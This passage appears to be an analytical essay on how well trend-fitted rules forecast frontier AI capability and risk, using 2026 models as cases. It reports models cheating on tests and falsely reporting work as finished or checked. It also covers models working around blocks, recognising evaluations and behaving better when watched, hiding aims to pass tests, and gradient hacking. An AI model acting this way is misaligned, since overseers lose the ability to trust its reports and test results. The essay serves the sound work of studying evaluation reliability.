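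Anthropic also pointed out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from older models, so a bend in the index's trend caused by AI would be evidence about those models. This is true, but it is not evidence against a doubling of the pace. It also means that the index cannot rule out that Mythos Preview itself speeds up research, because that effect will show up only in its successors' scores.

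Another argument rested on technical staff's estimate that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic replied that progress also depends on computing power, because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that staff productivity would have to rise roughly another tenfold for overall progress to double.

A simple formula shows what this estimate assumes. Suppose that the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of staff productivity:

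speedup of progress = (productivity gain)^e

If doubling the speed of progress takes a 40-fold productivity gain, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 1.3 times. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times, which implies an e of about 0.4. A 5.6-fold gain would then be enough to cross the threshold. So the argument depends heavily on e, and informed people's estimates of it differ by a factor of two. The fourfold figure is also rough, since it came from an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses, according to Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7.

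In the first weeks of internal use, staff several times credited Claude Mythos Preview with a major research contribution of its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias, because it investigated only positive claims and so would have missed any contribution that people had overlooked.

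Anthropic calls the four reasons independent, but the interviews and the follow-ups both rely on staff to judge how much credit AI deserves. If each favours Anthropic's conclusion by three to one and their errors are independent, together they favour it by nine to one. But if staff tend to give people too much credit in both, the combined evidence may be little better than three to one.

### How Anthropic reached its verdict

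Anthropic's main stated reason for its conclusion was that the model, after extensive use by staff, did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. The trend and the productivity estimates were not decisive. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination under the policy, based this qualitative judgement on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic considered the judgement well informed but found it hard to show its basis to outsiders, because the model did very well on any task defined precisely enough to serve as a test.

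It offered some examples of the model's failures instead:

- While writing a technical tutorial, it made four separate factual errors that the user had to catch, even though the user had asked twice for fact-checking.
- Asked whether Anthropic's own programming interface accepts two user messages in a row, it gave two confident and contradictory explanations before the user told it to run a test.
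- After optimising a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, in the hope of a lucky measurement.

These are convincing examples of poor research judgement. They are weaker evidence about the pace of research, because a model could speed up progress through a few narrow skills without being able to replace anyone. Anthropic considered this unlikely. It argued that so many talented people and so much computing power already go into improving models that only very broad abilities or extreme specialised ones could double the pace, and it expected staff to notice any extreme specialised abilities.

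Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months' work on the software around it. If the 18 were a random sample of staff, the share of all staff who thought it could already replace one might be anywhere from under 1% to about 27%. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but this time it did not do so. It was applying a correction learned from an earlier model to opinions about a more capable one. The August risk report relies on the same kind of fitted regularity.

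External testers found some support for both sides. Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights on an unpublished machine-learning problem, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. But the model judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. The task was also unusually easy to automate because it had a clear goal and fast feedback. The testers were short of time, so the model might have done better with longer runs.

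Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It said that its assessments increasingly depended on subjective judgement, and that late in the process it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

### Time horizons and hacking skills

Other organisations had their own trends. In May, METR put the 50% time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". This figure is a lower bound because only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were that long.

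A floor at that level doesn't show whether the trend had broken. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. If horizons then doubled every 207 days, as in METR's original trend, they would reach about 15 hours two months later. At the faster rate METR reported in January, sixfold in nine months, they would reach about 18. A true horizon of 18 hours would fit the faster trend and one of 40 hours would be far above it, but METR had too few long tasks to distinguish the two.

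The evidence was clearer for trends in hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute first estimated that models' cyber capability doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. It later shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview then exceeded even this faster trend.

Epoch AI found a similar break in its separate index of cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

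Some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, for two reasons that matter for any automated assessment. Testers had run several benchmarks on an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Scores on many of the benchmarks in the first comparisons were also close to the maximum, so the gap could not show until harder benchmarks appeared. Software that combined the early results under the name "Mythos Preview" would have assessed a model the partners never used.

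The break was also narrower than a general advance in hacking. An attacker has to discover a flaw and then write an exploit for it. Epoch AI's benchmarks mostly measure exploit writing, and its evidence of a large advance concerns that skill. Discovery is harder to judge. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that were false alarms.

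### Whether the trend had really broken

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after the Mythos Preview system card. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), the company acknowledged that Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, which it had held back. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a straight line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose about 13.6 AECI points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At that rate, Mythos Preview arrived about five months ahead of the trend.

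One reading is that progress had not accelerated. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size and adds that Anthropic probably evaluated it after a longer delay than other models. On this view, the Opus models are one series and Mythos Preview belongs to another, so a single line fitted through both would mix the effect of size with progress over time. Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale and also found a less impressive jump, although his conversion seems to have misplaced at least one earlier model.

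The comparison with Opus 4.7 is good evidence against a general acceleration at Anthropic, but it is weak evidence on whether help from Mythos Preview would cause one. Opus 4.7 came out less than two months after staff started using Mythos Preview, probably too soon for that help to have made much difference. For a safety assessment, it doesn't matter whether size or research caused the jump, because a rule that predicted capability from the release date would have been wrong either way.

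The index's error bars leave some doubt about the jump. In June, after refitting the index, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a score of 158.9, with a range of 156.2 to 162.8. It obtained such ranges by refitting 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These refits share most of their benchmarks, so they vary less than fits to different selections would. For a simple average, dropping a random fifth of the items produces only half as much variation as drawing the items from a larger pool. If the same holds for the index, the lower end of the range should be about 153.5. The old trend line was at about 153.1, assuming the 5.8-point gap from the April fit. A break from the trend is still the more likely explanation, especially as the models that followed also scored high, but the jump could have been much smaller than 5.8 points.

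Those later models help distinguish a one-time step from lasting acceleration. Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June, scored 161.3. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5, released in late July, a score of 162.1. The table compares their gains over Mythos Preview with the gains expected if growth had returned to 13.6 points a year or continued at one of the faster rates from the April chart.

| Model | Expected at 13.6 points a year | Expected at 28.8 | Expected at 67.4 | Measured gain |
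|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 11.6 | 2.4 |
| Opus 5 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 19.9 | 3.2 |

The measured gains are close to the old rate and rule out the fastest one. They are weaker evidence against a rate of 28.8, because the published upper limits for the two models are 6.5 and 8.4 points above Mythos Preview's score. Anthropic concluded that growth had returned to its old rate from a higher level, and that this was inconsistent with compounding acceleration. METR also tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and called the result consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. It noted that it could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities and that information from Anthropic had supported its view.

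The word "trend" can refer to more than one line here. In one passage, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as staying on the existing trend, meaning the line as raised by Mythos Preview, but its chart also shows Mythos 5 well above the line fitted to earlier models. If assessors may raise the line after each jump, a series of jumps could look like a series of on-trend models. Assessors can guard against this by counting the jumps as well as measuring the slope between them. By July there had been one jump, although Anthropic noted that Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old line and called the picture "not conclusive".

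The slope ratio could not have settled the matter because it includes only models that set a new record. Anthropic left out Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which did not beat Mythos Preview, so the ratio stayed the same. After an outlier 5.8 points above the line, the ratio excludes models that follow the old trend for about five months, even though they would show that growth had slowed again. Anthropic also left out Opus 5, which had the highest score so far, because it could not distinguish that score statistically from Mythos 5's.

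Anthropic supported its qualitative judgement somewhat better after April. For Mythos 5, it drew its examples of failure from a sample of 886 ordinary uses and counted how often each type occurred. The model stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 uses, reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't in 16, and worked around a block instead of stopping in 9. Claude identified these problems, so the counts leave out any it missed, but another assessor could repeat the procedure on the next model and compare the results.

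### What a rule fitted before April would have got right and wrong

A rule that forecast general capability from release date would have worked for most models but not for Mythos Preview. Its forecast for Opus 4.7 would have been within about a point, and its slope would have been about right for the models after Mythos Preview. If earlier models scattered around the trend line by about one point, the formula given earlier for eight models implies that the next model would fall within 3.1 points of the line 95% of the time. Mythos Preview was nearly twice that far above it. An assessor who noticed the error and raised the line would have had a usable rule again by June.

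On automated research, a rule's result would have depended on its inputs. A count of 40-hour marks would have raised an alarm, while the slope ratio could have given either result. Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold looks right so far, since neither the index nor the company's internal measures showed an AI-driven doubling by July. But Anthropic reached that conclusion by setting the tests aside and investigating the bend, and a fixed formula can't do either unless someone has built in the option.

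The old measures would have misled most about hacking. On CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, Anthropic measured a rise from 0.67 for Opus 4.6 to 0.83 for Mythos Preview, which looks like ordinary progress. Anthropic had also asked models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview could do it reliably. Repeated sampling can turn rare successes like Opus 4.6's into a forecast, but a rule based on CyberGym would have given them no weight.

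A general capability score would not have been a good substitute for a hacking test either. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have almost the same AECI score, so a formula that converted AECI points into hacking risk would have given them nearly the same hacking risk. But Anthropic found that Opus 5 produced a full Firefox exploit in 52% of 250 trials and Mythos 5 in 88%. On a set of flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, Opus 5 built 99 complete exploits and Mythos 5 built 132. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

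A rule that treated better behaviour in tests as a sign of lower risk would have wrongly rated Mythos Preview as less risky than earlier models. Anthropic called it their best-aligned model by a significant margin on essentially every dimension they could measure, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model they had released. Mythos Preview rarely misbehaved, but its greater capabilities meant it could do more damage when it did. Among earlier, weaker models, a fall in the rate of misbehaviour might well have meant a fall in risk. To assess Mythos Preview correctly, the rule would also have needed to account for how much harm each incident could cause, which an analyst could not have estimated well using data from models that could do little harm.

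The main danger fell outside the policy thresholds. Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. It judged that the risks covered by the policy would stay low, including the risk from novel biological weapons under a general release. Following those thresholds would have allowed a general release with the usual biological safeguards. Anthropic restricted access because its staff had seen what the model could do to real software.

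## How new behaviour changes what a test result shows

Claude Mythos Preview departed from the fitted trends mostly by doing better at things assessors already measured. A new model can also behave in a way that changes what the measurements mean. A score may no longer reflect the ability it used to, a pass may no longer be evidence of safety, or tests whose errors used to be independent may now be wrong together.

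### A score that no longer measures the ability

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than from any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

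| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 by the usual count. The highest of the three horizon figures is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every 207 days, as in METR's original trend, that gap equals more than two and a half years of progress. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

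Choosing a better weight for the cheating attempts would not help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. If it could have solved a share c of those six honestly, its real success rate is

(2 + 6c)/10

The model cheated on six of its ten attempts and succeeded honestly on two of the other four. Its success rate without cheating depends on c, the share of the six attempts that would have succeeded if made honestly. Counting the cheating as failure sets c to 0 and gives 20%, while counting it as success sets c to 1 and gives 80%. Discarding the six attempts leaves two successes out of four, or 50%, which assumes that c is one half. The test results can't determine c, because the model never made those six attempts honestly.

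Data from earlier models can't determine c either. If a model cheats once in 100 attempts, cheating changes its score by at most one percentage point whatever c is, so the old data fit every value of c about equally well. The value of c probably also varies between models, since one may cheat when it is stuck and another because cheating is quicker.

A correction might not transfer even between two sets of tests of the same model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found attempted cheating in 12% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples on hacking tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. So the model that cheated most on METR's tasks cheated slightly less than its predecessor on these tests. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions also affect the rate of cheating. OpenAI suggests the cheating may come from training the model to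 be persistent. If so, the same training made the model more capable and its scores harder to interpret.

Testers could close the loopholes and run the tasks again, but this means collecting new data rather than reweighting the old. When METR excluded the affected runs, it had little data left. It had none for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the upper end of the interval was 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

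Anthropic had a milder version of this problem with Mythos Preview. The model cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in its research tasks, one in the language-model training test and one in the forecasting test. Software checked every transcript for cheating and other faults, and staff checked the top-scoring runs by hand. Anthropic excluded the affected runs and still had enough valid runs to report a score. Software that took the best raw result without these checks could have recorded a new way of cheating as an advance in research skill.

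METR had no usable time horizon, so it relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models in software and research, and therefore would not fully automate AI research. This seems reasonable, and OpenAI's own tests also put the model below the company's thresholds for AI self-improvement. But a trend is weakest as evidence when a model might depart from it, as Mythos Preview did.

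METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns that the public should not treat the arrangement as robust oversight.

### A pass that stops being good news

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly overt, and that OpenAI had detected it and told METR about it. METR thought this meant OpenAI would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. But it said it could become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

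A small calculation shows how a good result can become bad news. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model passes a certain test 90% of the time. Among earlier models, misaligned ones passed 30% of the time. If the new model passes, the probability that it is misaligned is

(0.1 × 0.3)/(0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 3.6%

Suppose a misaligned model can recognise the test and hide its aims, so that it passes 95% of the time. Replacing 0.3 with 0.95 gives a 10.5% probability that a model that passes is misaligned, slightly above the assessor's starting estimate. The table also shows this probability for a model that fails.

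| How often a misaligned model passes | Risk after a pass | Risk after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.6% | 44% |
| 95% | 10.5% | 5.3% |

In the second row, a failure is reassuring, because a misaligned model would probably have avoided it. This is close to METR's view of GPT-5.6 Sol's overt faults. A failure can still reveal a different danger. For example, a model that carelessly deletes a user's files does damage even if it has no hidden aims.

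A pass and a failure on the same test can't both raise the risk that a model has hidden aims. By Bayes' theorem, the risks after each result, weighted by how likely that result is, must average out to the original 10%, so if a pass raises the risk, a failure must lower it. METR's position is consistent, and its worry can be answered by evidence, because it treats the overt faults as mildly reassuring.

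Choosing which row applies is harder. If the assessor thinks the two rows are equally likely, a misaligned model passes 62.5% of the time on average, and a pass lowers the risk to 7.2%. Fewer faults might also just mean the developer has trained the model better. METR does not think an ordinary pre-release evaluation can distinguish better training from successful evasion, because outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

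Assessors could estimate the pass rate by testing a model they know to be misaligned, perhaps one deliberately trained to misbehave. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends this kind of control and says that laboratories often build such models but hardly ever report how often a test catches them. But if the new model recognises the test and the control model doesn't, the test will look better at catching misalignment in the new model than it is.

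### How often models recognise a test

A model must be able to tell tests from real use if it is to behave well only during tests. By 2025, researchers had good evidence that leading models could tell the difference. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Needham and colleagues in which nine models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test. The study scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

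Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

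The method for measuring whether a model can recognise tests does not carry over well between models. Needham and colleagues picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and asked every model those questions. Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model, which raised scores by up to 0.08. They also found that questions chosen for one model could do little better than chance on another. An assessor who reuses last year's questions might therefore conclude that a new model can't recognise tests, when the questions don't suit it.

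These studies ask the model to decide whether a transcript is a test. Other researchers look for unprompted signs that a model suspects it is being tested, usually in its written reasoning. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words, which can reveal suspicion the model never writes down. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) covers an OpenAI study in which six models took a test of whether they respect warnings. *SayDo* (2026) is a safety benchmark for models that control robots.

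| Models and tests | Signs of awareness in tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, automated audits | 7.6% of turns | about 0.3% of turns |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, UK AISI's sabotage tests | 3.2% and 9% | no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo Research's scheming tests | 16% of samples | no figure |
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint, Apollo Research's tests | 43% of samples | no figure |
| Six OpenAI models, respecting warnings | 57.0% to 83.7% | 4.6% to 23.5% |
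| Robot control, single-turn and continuous | 19% and 6% of episodes | no figure |

The range for OpenAI's models alone is 3% to 84%, partly because some tests look more artificial than others and partly because researchers counted different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, supports treating these things as different quantities. It concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

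Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test much less often than GPT-5.5 had. But OpenAI's own monitor detected slightly more *metagaming*, meaning reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. The developer's choice of measure would therefore determine whether a rule counted awareness as having fallen or risen.

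OpenAI says that Apollo's figure may have fallen because the model notices tests less often or because its awareness has become less visible. There is some evidence against deliberate concealment. When OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol to control features of its own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, the model succeeded in only 1.3% of cases where the reasoning ran to about 5,000 tokens, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5. UK AISI also found that the model could not yet reliably develop and sustain hidden reasoning without detection.

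A model may also notice a test without mentioning it, as happened in most of the turns where Anthropic found test awareness in Mythos Preview. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Finding few mentions of testing in a model's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

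### What recognition does to behaviour

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters to an assessment mainly because it can change how the model behaves. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The effect varies a great deal in both size and direction.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the largest change between successive models, based on a small experiment. The experiment used a honeypot, an environment built to tempt a model into taking a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's shortcut rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced Claude Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. An analyst who used the Fable 5.1 results to correct for the effect of announcing a test would multiply the rate measured with that line by about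 1.1, whereas Fable 5.2 needed a factor of nearly five.

peralice calls the work very tentative, chose the most telling change from an earlier experiment, and later became less sure how to interpret the result. But some further observations point the same way. Fable 5.2 took very few shortcuts in most of the honeypots, yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. Some runs that had looked honest also turned out on closer inspection to include false claims about the solution.

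Anthropic tested the effect of awareness of being tested by suppressing the internal patterns associated with it in an early version of Mythos Preview. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with the patterns suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without suppression. So awareness accounted for part of Mythos Preview's good results, but apparently not most of them.

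*SayDo* found a correlation in the same direction. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obviously dangerous situation may both look like a test and prompt more caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer to the test, then guessed that the testers wanted it to continue, and continued.

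In OpenAI's study of warnings, by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in comparable real use, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. People usually fear the opposite, that models behave better when tested. The result depended on what the model guessed the test was for. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that it was supposed to respect warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, presumably because it took the warning for an attack.

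Infobae notes that the test cases only approximately matched the real cases and that six models are a small sample. Apollo Research found similar confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol, which completely misidentified one test's purpose in about 70% of samples. Applying the same correction for awareness to every result would therefore make some estimates worse, even if the correction were the right size on average, because the estimated risk needs to go up when a model has guessed the desired answer and down when it has guessed wrong.

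OpenAI tries to avoid the problem by making tests hard to distinguish from use. In its deployment simulation, the new model writes the last reply in real conversations held with the previous model. OpenAI found very little metagaming in these simulations. For GPT-5.5, the simulated rates of misbehaviour typically differed from the rates in actual use by a factor of 1.5. That is good accuracy for rare behaviour, but people were already using the model when this test was done.

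The conversations in such a simulation also come from people using an older model. thezvi quotes an OpenAI announcement from July about an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In limited use, the model showed unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's "existing deployment evaluations had not captured". OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It now argues that tests should match the mix and length of real tasks. This is sensible but hard to do when a new ability changes how people use a model.

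### How much a clean red-team result can prove

In red-teaming, people or software deliberately try to make a model cause harm. A clean result, with no harmful answers, sounds reassuring, but how reassuring it should be depends on how common harmful answers would be if the model were dangerous. Kaur compares a model that gives a harmful answer to a share p of prompts with one that does so half as often. A clean result on n independent prompts favours the safer model by a factor of

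((1 − p/2)/(1 − p))^n

The table applies this to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| Harm rate of the more dangerous model | Factor favouring the safer model after 520 clean answers | Prompts needed for a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

A benchmark of ordinary size gives good evidence about common harms but almost none about very rare ones. The mathematics is old, as Kaur acknowledges, and the harm rates are assumed rather than measured. The calculation also overstates the evidence from real benchmarks, because their prompts are not independent. If 25 prompts come from each template and the answers within a template have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

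A test by a skilled attacker can provide far more evidence than a list of prompts. Suppose an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, that one failure favours safety by nine to one, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign also breaks 85% of safe models, its failure favours safety by only 1.5 to one. If it breaks both kinds equally often, its failure provides no evidence, however high its success rate. The campaign counts as one trial even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the attacker chooses each prompt in response to the last answer.

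If a new unsafe model recognises the attack and behaves well, the nine-to-one factor falls towards one, even though the testers follow the same procedure as before.

Combining many such tests doesn't help either. If a model decides to behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested, that single decision determines all its answers. Kaur points out that, by a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality, the answers together can't reveal more about the model's safety than the decision does. There is then much less evidence than the number of tests suggests.

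### Results that fail together

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each support the claim that the next model isn't scheming. If the papers are treated as independent evidence, they make scheming look very unlikely. But they may all rely on the same theory of model behaviour, for instance that a model acts out a character it learned in training. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong.

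Suppose a safe model would pass each study with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.4. Suppose also that a model with a 20% initial chance of being unsafe passes all ten studies. If the studies are independent, each pass halves the odds that the model is unsafe. Ten passes divide the odds by 1,024, which lowers the risk from 20% to about 0.02%.

Now add a probability q that a shared assumption is false, in which case unsafe models pass at the same rate as safe ones. The ten passes then multiply the odds of the model being unsafe by

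(1 − q) × 0.5¹⁰ + q

The table gives the resulting risk for different numbers of studies.

| Studies, all passed | Independent | q = 10% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% | 16% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% | 11% |
| 100 | effectively zero | 2.4% | 11% |

With q at 10%, the risk after ten studies is about 100 times the risk calculated by treating them as independent. With q at 50%, ten studies provide no more evidence than one independent study. Adding 90 more studies makes almost no difference in either case, but lowering q from 10% to 5% halves the risk to about 1.3%. An assessor with ten clean results would learn much more by checking the assumption they share than by commissioning an eleventh study that relies on it.

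It also helps if the studies rely on different assumptions. If only five of the ten depend on the doubtful assumption, the risk with q at 10% is 0.1%. Anthropic's experiment on Mythos Preview suggests that real tests may often be similarly mixed. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested clearly affected cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking, so these results did not all depend equally on that awareness. The experiment covered one early version of one model and could detect only the kinds of awareness that the suppressed patterns represent.

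Bowkis and colleagues identify other reasons why studies can be wrong together. AI agents that do the research may share weights and training data, or may have learned from the same flawed reward, and the human reviewers may share biases. A reader can notice that two papers use the same technique, but other connections are harder to see, because a group of studies can depend on one another even if no two are correlated.

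Suppose two unknown conditions each have a 50% chance of holding, independently of each other. Study A errs if the first holds, study B errs if the second holds, and study C errs if both or neither hold. Comparing the studies two at a time would show no correlation between their errors. But all three err together a quarter of the time, twice as often as they would if all three erred independently.

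The most serious difficulty for a rule fitted on earlier models is that the correlations between studies' errors can change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues use the example of *gradient hacking*, in which a model influences its own training by choosing how to behave during it. Studies that leave out this possibility may all be right about models that can't do it, but they fail together once a model can. An analyst studying the earlier models would have found no shared errors and might reasonably have concluded that the studies were independent. The analyst would have measured the past correlation correctly, but the combined estimate for the new model could still be wrong by a factor of 100.

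Nobody has shown that gradient hacking has caused a failure like this, but the argument does not depend on it. Tests that assume a model behaves the same way during testing as in real use have the same weakness, and the measurements of evaluation awareness are a more immediate reason to doubt that assumption.

Relying on fewer studies would leave fewer connections to work out, but if an AI agent selects them, the assessor has to trust its judgement about which ones matter. According to Bowkis and colleagues, having AI systems debate the safety assessment doesn't solve the problem either. Existing methods of this kind break a question into smaller ones and combine the answers by simple logic, but they have no good way to combine probabilities whose errors are correlated. The paper suggests testing agents on sets of correlated events with known outcomes, which would at least show how well they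 handle familiar kinds of correlation.

### What a Bayesian network can and cannot represent

As Bowkis and colleagues note, safety-case researchers have proposed Bayesian networks for mapping these connections. For the ten studies, an analyst would draw one node for whether the model is safe, one for whether the shared assumption holds, and ten for the results. Arrows run from the first two nodes to every result. Each result then needs a table with four entries:

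| Model | Assumption | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | True | 0.8 |
| Safe | False | 0.8 |
| Unsafe | True | 0.4 |
| Unsafe | False | 0.8 |

With a 20% initial chance that the model is unsafe and a 10% chance that the assumption is false, the network gives the same 2.5% as the earlier calculation. It can also calculate the probability that the assumption was false, which would be 99% if someone later proved that the model was unsafe despite its ten passes. An assessor who disagrees with an arrow or number can change it and see how much the result changes.

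A table for a result that depends on k yes-or-no conditions needs 2^k entries, so ten conditions require 1,024. Analysts can reduce the number by assuming that the conditions act separately, but that may leave out the interactions that matter in a new model.

The 10% is also hard to justify. Even if assessors could verify that the assumption held for each of twenty earlier models, that record would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 14%, which would raise the network's risk estimate to 3.4%. This calculation also assumes that the new model comes from the same group as the earlier ones, so it doesn't cover a model that differs from them in a relevant way.

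A network also contains only the conditions someone has thought to include. Before the OpenAI study of warnings, an analyst might have drawn an arrow from "the model suspects a test" to "the model passes". The results suggest that the network also needs a node for what the model thinks the test is measuring. More data on the original nodes might not have revealed this, because none of them represented that belief.

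The analyst can add a catch-all node for an unknown problem that would make every test uninformative. This avoids the absurdly low risk estimate of 0.02%, but because the node doesn't describe a specific problem, the analyst has no basis for estimating its probability or working out which further test would help. The combined risk then depends almost entirely on the analyst's guess at that probability. In the ten-study example, a 1% chance of an unknown shared problem gives a risk of about 0.3%, a 10% chance gives 2.5%, and a 50% chance gives 11%.

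## How to tell that a model lies outside the fitted range, and when to hand over to people

An assessor can better guess the chance of an unknown problem by checking how closely the new model resembles earlier ones. Software can do much of this checking. When the resemblance is poor, an integrator can decline to give a verdict and hand the case to people.

### Checks on the recorded scores

Analysts can check a rule without a new model by fitting it on earlier models and testing it on later ones, for a series of cut-off dates, as in Anthropic's walk-forward analysis. A rule that works only on models from its own period will do badly on this test. But developers release few major models, so the record is short. A rule that fails on 30% of new releases would still pass three such tests in a row 34% of the time. The record also covers only past changes, and the next change may be of a different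 kind.

The integrator can also measure how far a new model's evidence lies from past evidence. Let x and y be its scores on two tests, in standard deviations from the past average, and let ρ be the correlation between the tests among past models. The usual measure of distance is

d = √((x² − 2ρxy + y²)/(1 − ρ²))

Suppose coding and hacking scores have a correlation of 0.9. A model one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of about 1.0, which is ordinary. A model one standard deviation above average on coding and one below on hacking has a distance of about 4.5, because that combination is unusual even though neither score is unusual by itself. The model may be hiding its hacking skill, or the developer may have removed hacking material from the training data. The distance is the same in both cases, so a person has to investigate the cause.

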